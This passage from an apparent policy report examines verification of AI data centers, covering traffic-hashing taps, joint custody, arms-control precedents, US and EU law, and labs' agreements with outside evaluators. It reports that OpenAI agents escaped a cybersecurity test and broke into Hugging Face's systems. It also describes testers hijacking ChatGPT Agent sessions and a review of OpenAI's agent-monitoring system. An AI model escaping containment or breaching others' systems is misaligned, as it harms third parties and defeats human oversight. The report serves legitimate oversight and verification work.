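The link could still leak secrets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the reference site would produce about 4,000 terabytes of hashes a year, even if each hash covered 100 packets. That is a constant flow of about 1 Gb/s of random-looking data. If someone replaced the hashes with pieces of a one-terabyte model, the whole model would leak in a little over two hours. The operator can compare the hashes with its own copies, but a security chief may not want to rely on that check alone.

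The parties could avoid most of this risk by keeping the hashes on site in storage that both sides guard. Once an hour, the recorder would combine that hour's hashes into a single 32-byte hash and send only that to the verifier, for a total of about 280 kilobytes a year. If the operator later changed the stored hashes, they would no longer match the hash the verifier holds.

#### Spare units

The verifier can deliver more units than the site needs and let the operator choose which ones to install and which to take apart. Suppose the uplink tap needs 150 FPGA boards and the verifier delivers 300. The operator picks half at random and takes them apart in its laboratory, which destroys them and adds $750,000 to the cost. If the verifier had rigged five boards, the operator would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

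If the verifier rigged only one board, the chance of being caught would be 50%. That may still deter a covert adversary who would lose more by being caught than it would gain from the theft, because the theft can happen only if the operator installs the rigged board instead of destroying it. Random choice also stops the verifier from sending a rigged board to a particular pod. Random choice doesn't help much against a flaw in the shared design, since every board has the same flaw and the laboratory may not recognize it.

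#### Joint custody

After the operator has chosen the boards, the verifier needs to know that nobody alters them before or after installation. Both sides can put their own locks and seals on the cabinet and watch it with their own cameras. Nuclear inspectors use a seal made from a loop of many thin optical strands. Closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random, leaving a pattern that an inspector photographs and compares with the seal on the next visit.

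Joint custody makes repairs slower because neither side can open the cabinet alone. If a pod earns $100,000 a day, a six-hour wait for the verifier's technician would cost about $25,000. If the fault cut off the whole building, the loss across all 780 pods would be about $19.5 million. The parties should therefore install sealed spares alongside the working units.

#### Mixed teams

Inspection teams can include people from both sides and from a third country, so that members can watch one another work. Similarly, Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's sites since the early 1990s.

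At a data center, inspectors could leave their own devices at the gate and use tools that both sides have examined. They would check seals, cables and racks, so they would not need a login, as an embedded evaluator would. The operator will probably want the right to refuse individual inspectors, but it could abuse that right. In 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

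### Conflicts with security guidance

The security chief and the verifier want many of the same things. RAND recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave machines that hold model weights, and these limits also make smuggling harder for a dishonest operator. Shielded racks and searches at the door also help both. Their conflicts are mostly over who controls the equipment.

| Security advice | Conflict with monitoring | Possible compromise |
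|---|---|---|
| Do sensitive work on completely isolated networks (RAND) | The verifier needs a record of what happens inside | Keep the record on site and send out one hash an hour |
| Ban wireless devices (draft SL5 standard) | Jammers and radio sensors are wireless devices | Exempt sealed units that have no data connection to the servers |
| Fix flaws within hours and take systems that can't be patched offline (NCSC) | Neither side can change a jointly sealed tap alone | Approve spares of a second design in advance |
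| Let in only people the company has vetted | The verifier chooses its own inspectors | Escort them and keep them away from screens and keyboards |

Jammers are especially hard to admit because they work only if the operator can't predict the noise, but noise that only the verifier knows could also carry stolen data. The verifier could commit to the noise's starting value each morning and reveal it the next day, so that the operator could compare a recording with what the jammer should have sent. This would expose a leak a day late, which may deter a verifier that fears being caught but wouldn't undo the theft of an encryption key.

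Patching creates the more serious conflict. If researchers find a flaw in the gateway, the operator should disconnect it within hours under the NCSC's advice, but routing traffic around it would leave that traffic unrecorded. The safest rule is to stop uplink traffic through that gateway until an approved spare is running. The operator would then lose revenue every time someone found a flaw, which is another reason to keep the device simple.

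### Lessons from arms control

#### Information barriers

Radiation from a nuclear warhead can reveal how the warhead works. Inspectors therefore need an information barrier, a system like CIVET that shows them only an agreed result. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes together. Britain and Norway later built one from simple electronics and showed that a state without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to make them.

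Technology for checking that a state has dismantled its warheads has worked in demonstrations, but no treaty has used it for that purpose. One persistent problem is that a device may contain secrets after measuring a warhead, so the host won't let the inspectors take it home and they can't fully examine it. Computers that have handled model weights would create the same problem. The parties can reduce it by picking two identical units at random before the measurement, using one and letting the inspectors take the other apart.

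The simplest measurements have the best record. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this case and argues that AI has no comparable measurement for predicting whether a system will cause harm.

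That objection applies to only part of a tap audit. Checking a file against its hash is as objective as counting neutrons, but experts could disagree about whether a conversation helped someone design a weapon.

#### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors into factories that have nothing to do with weapons. Under its rules for managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

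In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise over inspections of a uranium enrichment plant. Brazil wouldn't show inspectors its centrifuges, which it considered a commercial secret. The inspectors agreed to see the surrounding pipes and valves instead, which let them check the flow of uranium. Amodo proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which the parties agree on a few claims to check and keep everything else hidden.

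By July 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total. They were less successful with weapons that states hid. Syria, for example, kept using chemical weapons after it had supposedly given them up. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 28 years.

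#### Where the comparison fails

Some of these rules would defeat the purpose of inspection in a data center. Chemicals leave traces that inspectors can find after a cleanup, but an operator can erase a server's memory in minutes. Inspectors will learn little about what a machine was doing if the operator may log off and clear it before they enter. The tap's record fills this gap because it still contains hashes of the earlier traffic. Letting the operator cover equipment may be harmless when it hides one tank in a factory, but a covered server could be the one that holds the secret model.

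Leaks are also worse at AI data centers than at nuclear weapons sites, because stolen model weights are ready to use on any suitable computers, while a state that steals a warhead design still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory. Taps also stay in place for years, while chemical inspectors leave after a few days, so an attacker has much longer to find a way in.

Arms control also took time that governments may not have with AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues more optimistically that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once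 they want to.

The 1963 test ban shows what can happen without that preparation. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only what outsiders can see from a satellite.

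### Inspectors instead of technology

Scher and Thiergart hope to avoid that outcome by relying on people. They argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start immediately, and would mainly count chips and set up cameras so that no one removes chips unnoticed.

The best precedent is the monitoring of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Under the same 1987 treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates for 13 years, while their Soviet and later Russian counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could X-ray missile containers leaving the factory, so they didn't have to see the production line. An uplink tap similarly monitors data leaving a data center over the network. But it would miss a one-terabyte model carried out on a drive in someone's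 pocket, which is much easier to hide than a missile leaving by rail.

Inspection works best when the permitted state of a machine is easy to see. An inspector can confirm that a rack is off, that chips are still in place or that no one has replaced a slow cable with a fast one. Inspectors can look for hidden hardware by opening a small sample of servers. If they opened 300 of the reference site's 25,000 servers and found nothing suspicious, they could say with 95% confidence that the operator had tampered with fewer than 1% of them. At an hour per server, two inspectors would need about a month. But 1% of the site is 250 servers, or 2,000 accelerators, and a one-hour check might miss a clever modification.

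An inspector can't tell by looking at a running accelerator whether it is training a model or answering customers. Finding out would require either access to the software and logs, which again puts trade secrets at risk, or tools like taps and replay. More inspection also means more visitors, which makes the security chief's problem worse even as it eases the engineers' problem.

Physical inspection can replace immature monitoring technology in an agreement to switch machines off or slow their connections, with satellites used to look for new sites. It is a poor substitute in an agreement that lets some training continue or restricts how people use approved models. A government may be able to get inspectors into a domestic site with a search warrant, but a rival state's inspectors can enter only if the host agrees.

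### Suspicion between the United States and China

Chinese officials have already accused an American company of hiding controls in AI hardware. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The agency cited calls from American lawmakers for chips that report their location, but published no technical evidence.

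Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote "kill switches". Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that adding them would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. China could not fully confirm the denial, since a complete inspection would destroy the chip. An American feature meant to verify a chip's location can look to China like a tool for spying or sabotage. A tap that engineers from both countries design and take apart would be easier to defend against such a charge.

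The US government is similarly suspicious of Chinese parts and is drafting measures that could bar Chinese-made data center equipment from critical infrastructure, according to The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure*, which cites Reuters. Officials are examining power meters and fiber-optic equipment, both of which a retrofit might need. Some large transceiver makers, including Eoptolink, are Chinese, so a ban could also worsen the parts shortage.

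Joint testing would also face resistance. According to mobilenet.cz's *Konec „Made in China“ v amerických sítích?*, the US communications regulator has proposed to stop Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block an agreement before technical limits do.

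#### The autumn 2026 talks

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI and set up an "incident line" for safety emergencies, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

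Neither step puts monitoring equipment in a data center. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting, held days after Washington tightened controls on chip technology, brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

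Even the incident line lacks a reliable supply of information. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the US and China don't currently provide what it would need. Neither country has an obvious body ready to run an inspectorate. The main US government agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for AISI, and China has no central equivalent.

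#### A joint proposal

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 authors, including Chinese, American and European scholars. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, so monitoring built into infrastructure doesn't replace the other two. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies.

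In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favors tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. A tap would be a good early project because engineers could test it on a rack that runs only a public model. Each country's specialists could try to break the tap and publish what they found. This would not put anyone's secrets at risk or require either country to admit a foreign inspector to a working data center.

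## What the law protects and what it can compel

An operator can agree to put taps on its own cables, but it can't waive the rights of customers whose messages travel over those cables. If the operator refuses, a government needs a legal power to make it accept the taps. Neither the United States nor the EU has a law written for this purpose, so a retrofit would depend on existing rules and on bills that Congress hasn't passed.

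### Customers' messages

#### US wiretap and stored-data law

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications, meaning to acquire their contents with a device. A tap fits that description closely. The act makes an exception if one party to the communication consents. A company that runs its own chatbot is arguably a party to every conversation and so can consent for itself, but a company that only rents out the machines isn't a party. At Colossus 1, which Anthropic agreed to use in full, the owner would need consent from Anthropic or its users.

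California and some other states require everyone in a conversation to consent. The safest course is to have users agree to the taps in the terms of service before installation begins. Under the federal act, courts can award $10,000 to each person whose messages are unlawfully intercepted. A million users could in theory claim $10 billion, which is more than the reference site cost.

Recording only hashes gives limited legal protection, because the tap has to take in the whole message before hashing it, and a court could treat that step as the interception. In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge let users sue Google over automated scanning of their messages. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), another court held that investigators had searched a computer by hashing its files and comparing the hashes with those of known illegal images. The operator could argue that a hash reveals nothing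 about a message's meaning, but that argument fails if the verifier can guess the message and check the guess against the hash.

The Stored Communications Act becomes relevant at the audit, when the operator takes saved messages to the evaluation facility. It generally bars companies that offer messaging or storage to the public from disclosing customers' messages without consent or legal process, though how far this covers chatbots is uncertain. A company may give records that don't reveal message contents to a private auditor, but usually not to a US government agency without consent or legal process. If a hash counts as such a record, a private inspectorate could receive it more easily than a regulator could.

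#### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for the organization that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The verifier could therefore probably keep the hashes freely, as long as each covers enough text to make it hard to guess. The GDPR still applies in full to the operator because it holds the messages, and the operator would have to tell users that a verifier receives the hashes.

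It is harder to say how long the operator may keep messages just so that someone can check them later. The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and users can ask for deletion sooner. An operator can refuse if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but an American statute or a private agreement doesn't create that kind of obligation.

The EU's Court of Justice might strike down even an EU law that required data centers to keep messages for audits. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. That directive covered only details such as who contacted whom and when, while an audit needs the messages themselves.

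#### Promises not to log

Some business customers have contracts that bar the AI company from keeping their prompts or replies, so it couldn't answer an audit of that traffic. Such contracts often let the company keep data when the law requires it. A statute requiring retention would therefore protect the company from breach-of-contract claims, but a voluntary agreement with a verifier would not.

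### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

OpenAI faced this conflict in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025.

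The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage. A monitoring agreement couldn't safely copy that exemption, since an operator could run forbidden work through an exempt account.

Litigants also seek stored messages. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. An operator that kept every message for a verifier would face similar demands from anyone who sued it.

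The parties could reduce the problem by choosing the sample early. If the verifier picked 3,000 replies within a day of their being sent, the operator could then delete the rest on its usual schedule. The reference site could send 58 billion replies a day, so the operator would keep only about one in 19 million for the audit. The verifier could not re-examine the deleted replies later with better software, and customers with no-logging contracts would still have to accept a day's storage.

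A legislature could also bar other uses of the stored data. US census law already bars courts from ordering businesses to hand over the copies they keep of their census returns.

### Trade secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get permission to sell pesticides. It objected to the EPA publishing some of the data and using it to assess rivals' products. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on the law in force when the company submitted them.

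| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing definite | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential | Revealing the data, or using it for rivals, could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could use and reveal some data on stated terms | No taking, because Monsanto knew the terms |

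Monsanto could claim money after the disclosure but couldn't stop it in advance. Money would do little to help an AI company whose model weights had leaked.

A monitoring law should therefore specify from the start who may see which data and for what purpose. Even then, the government might still have to pay compensation. The court treated permission to sell pesticides as a benefit to which the government could attach conditions, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it refused to treat selling raisins the same way. It's hard to predict which case a court would follow for data centers.

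#### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 points, including who owns the datasets, how large they are and whether they contain personal information. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, notes that the statute doesn't define how much detail is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general categories and named no specific datasets.

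xAI sued California's attorney general, arguing among other things that the state's disclosure law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets. The company can point to *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 appeals court decision that blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. But both laws involve disclosure to the public. A tap audit is easier to defend because only a verdict leaves the evaluation facility.

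#### Equipment on the operator's property

A law that forced an operator to host the verifier's recorders could itself be a taking of the operator's property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), New York required a landlord to let a cable company attach wires and small boxes to her building. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, however little space the equipment used.

The government could still require the recorders if it paid compensation, which might be small for a few cabinets. It could also have the operator buy and own some of the equipment, such as the splitters. But that wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because the verifier has to control the device that makes the hashes.

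### Getting into the building

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If a company turns an inspector away, the government usually needs an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as the government chose the site by a neutral method such as a random draw.

A few closely regulated industries have less protection against inspection without a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Data centers are not among them, so a monitoring law that relied on entry without a warrant would be legally risky.

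#### The chemical weapons law

Congress applied these rules to international inspectors in 1998, in the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the company for consent, which the company may refuse for any reason. If it refuses, the government can seek an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. That warrant could be hard to get if the suspicion came from another country's secret intelligence.

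The same law lets companies seek compensation from the US government for property that the inspectors take. It also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate had approved the treaty on the condition that samples collected in the United States never go abroad for analysis.

An AI agreement could borrow most of these terms. Keeping the evaluation facility inside the data center would address the same concern as the rule on samples. The presidential veto would be more damaging, because China would presumably demand one too, and either country could use it to protect the sites where cheating mattered most.

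#### A tap that stays

A permanent tap needs consent or a new statute, because neither an inspection warrant nor a criminal wiretap order would authorize one. An inspection warrant covers only a visit, and a wiretap order requires evidence of a specific crime and lasts no more than 30 days before renewal.

The closest American precedent is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which made phone companies build their networks so that police could carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. Building in this kind of access can also create a security risk. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone networks and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

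### What foreign inspectors may see

US export rules can apply even when a visitor takes nothing out of the country. If a Chinese citizen inspects equipment in Memphis and learns controlled technology from it, the law generally treats this as an export to China. The operator would need a license or an exception before the visit. Opening a server, reading a wiring plan or discussing how engineers configured the network might reveal controlled technology, but looking at the outside of a rack probably would not.

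Sending a hash to Beijing is much easier to defend than the work done in the evaluation facility and in the laboratory where each side takes the other's equipment apart. To reduce the risk there, the operator's staff could handle the American hardware while foreign inspectors watch the results on a separate screen.

Equipment that crosses the border also needs permission. If the United States sent accelerators to China for replay, it would be exporting chips that its own rules restrict. An existing exception covers some items for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI agreement would need its own exception.

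A Justice Department rule also limits China's access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, even when the data is encrypted or has no names attached. Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies.

Export law can also be used against models directly. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

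### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the strongest access powers of the laws already in force. The European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

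Officials who receive this material must protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need for the assessment and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty to delete is hard to reconcile with keeping a record that can be checked years later.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power and time used in training, which a verifier could compare with a tap's record. But the Act's rules on these models don't give the Commission power to enter a data center or attach equipment to its cables. The rules also cover only models offered in the EU, so they don't apply to a secret model kept inside the data center.

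### The American bills

Congress has several proposals before it, mostly aimed at models and the companies that develop them. The table shows how far each would reach.

| Proposal | Models | Staff and records | Data center hardware | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | Yes, both | Perhaps, through access to "systems" | In a House committee; under revision |
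| MONITOR Act | Yes, with approval before release | None reported | None reported | Announced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit what goes into development; no taps reported | Discussion draft |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Yes, including weights | Software files needed to run the model | No | Introduced in the Senate in July |
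| Warner's data center bill | No | Yearly reports on power, water and land | Describes the site but not its computing | Introduced in the Senate in July |

#### FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the broadest access clause for an outside verifier. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization and give it the unredacted records and the access to staff and systems that its work reasonably required. Developers could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the organization would have to report any serious limit on its access.

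A verifier might argue that "systems" includes network equipment, but the organization's task is to assess how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a developer could reply that this doesn't require a tap. The duty falls on the developer, so if the developer rents its machines, the clause doesn't clearly bind the landlord who controls the cables.

Refusing access could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. If the reference site earned $78 million a day, as the earlier estimate of $100,000 per pod implies, a single violation would cost at most 1.3% of its revenue. A company with something serious to hide might pay that rather than grant access.

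The bill's emergency power is much stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development for 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. These could in principle include monitoring, though only an uplink tap is likely to be ready that quickly.

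LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that lets stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that outline, a state could try to require taps, but only at sites within its borders.

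#### MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block models that seem too dangerous.

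The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to taps because it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input, and the government would need a way to check that companies stayed within any limit on it. An evaluator working at the company could read its logs, and a tap could help show whether those logs were complete.

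The sponsors, one Republican and two Democrats, released an outline on November 19 that included civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay would at least leave time to test retrofit equipment.

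#### Senator Warner's package

A proposal by Senator Mark Warner would require companies to give the National Security Agency an advanced model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Companies that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. They wouldn't need the agency's approval to release the model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

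Warner's separate data center bill would require sites that draw at least 25 megawatts to report their electricity and water use each year, and the government would publish the figures. The bill would also cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented disclosure. Public power figures could help a verifier notice large undeclared sites, but the verifier couldn't use a yearly total to tell training from inference. At 10 kW for a server with eight H100s, the threshold corresponds to about 20,000 accelerators, not counting power for cooling. The clusters of 5,000 that worried Scher and Thiergart would fall well below it.

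#### Other bills and their prospects

Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November, models would also go to the NSA before release, along with information about their training. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead with a release if the agency missed its deadline. The bill closest to the idea of taps is an older one, S.2938 from 2025. According to the text on congress.wiki, it calls only for a plan with proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware.

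Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for new rules on data centers and frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

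States are acting sooner, but they aren't requiring taps either. Tam reports in *United States* that California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor who found that a company's logs were unreliable would have a concrete reason to ask for a tap, but the company could refuse unless the law gave the auditor the power to require one.

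## What access AI companies have accepted

Unless a law requires taps, a retrofit depends on what companies will agree to. In 2026, the leading American developers let outsiders test unreleased models, read internal records and work in their offices. The negotiations over these deals indicate which secrets companies guard most closely and what they will trade, though none of the deals is evidence that a company would accept a tap.

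### Government testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST.

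Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The announcement mentions sharing information and improving products but does not mention publishing results.

These tests help companies find security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's discovery of two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take control of a session about half the time by combining these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. A verifier could offer a similar benefit, because a survey of the cables and mock attacks on the gateway would also find weaknesses that the operator wants to fix.

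Model testing is a weak precedent for network taps, though, because CAISI can test a model without entering the data center or learning what else the computers there are doing.

### Promises of employee-level access

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Investigators with a network tap's record could have looked for such gaps themselves by asking for the data behind each hash.

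In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

Evaluators responded with a public letter of minimum conditions, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and more than 200 other researchers. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes these as terms the labs would have to meet first. The signatories wanted broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

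On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work. Trump called it "morally binding". A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies criticizes the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the measures, and used the firmer word "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards.

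Those meetings could still help someone planning a retrofit. The signatories include a major chip vendor, a large cloud provider and several developers, and a retrofit would need the cooperation of all three kinds of company.

### Bargaining over publication and secrets

The companies' first negotiating position was much stricter than their September promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

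Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

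OpenAI's position had already softened since the previous year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included contract terms that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. In a pilot that began in July 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

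That pilot's on-site conditions are a closer precedent for a retrofit. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. A verifier could accept similar terms for cable inspections, but the tap itself would need different terms, because if the company controlled the device that makes the hashes, the verifier would have to trust the company that they were accurate.

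An inspectorate that covers a whole industry could comply with a ban on working for two labs at once by assigning a separate team to each company, but it would need more engineers and would be slower to notice a trick that two operators share. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organizations.

METR (2026) describes an evaluator's policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. An inspectorate could protect its wiring surveys in the same way.

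### Anthropic's three tiers

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and check whether they behave as intended. The companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In their letter, the evaluators argued against this kind of tie.

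Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

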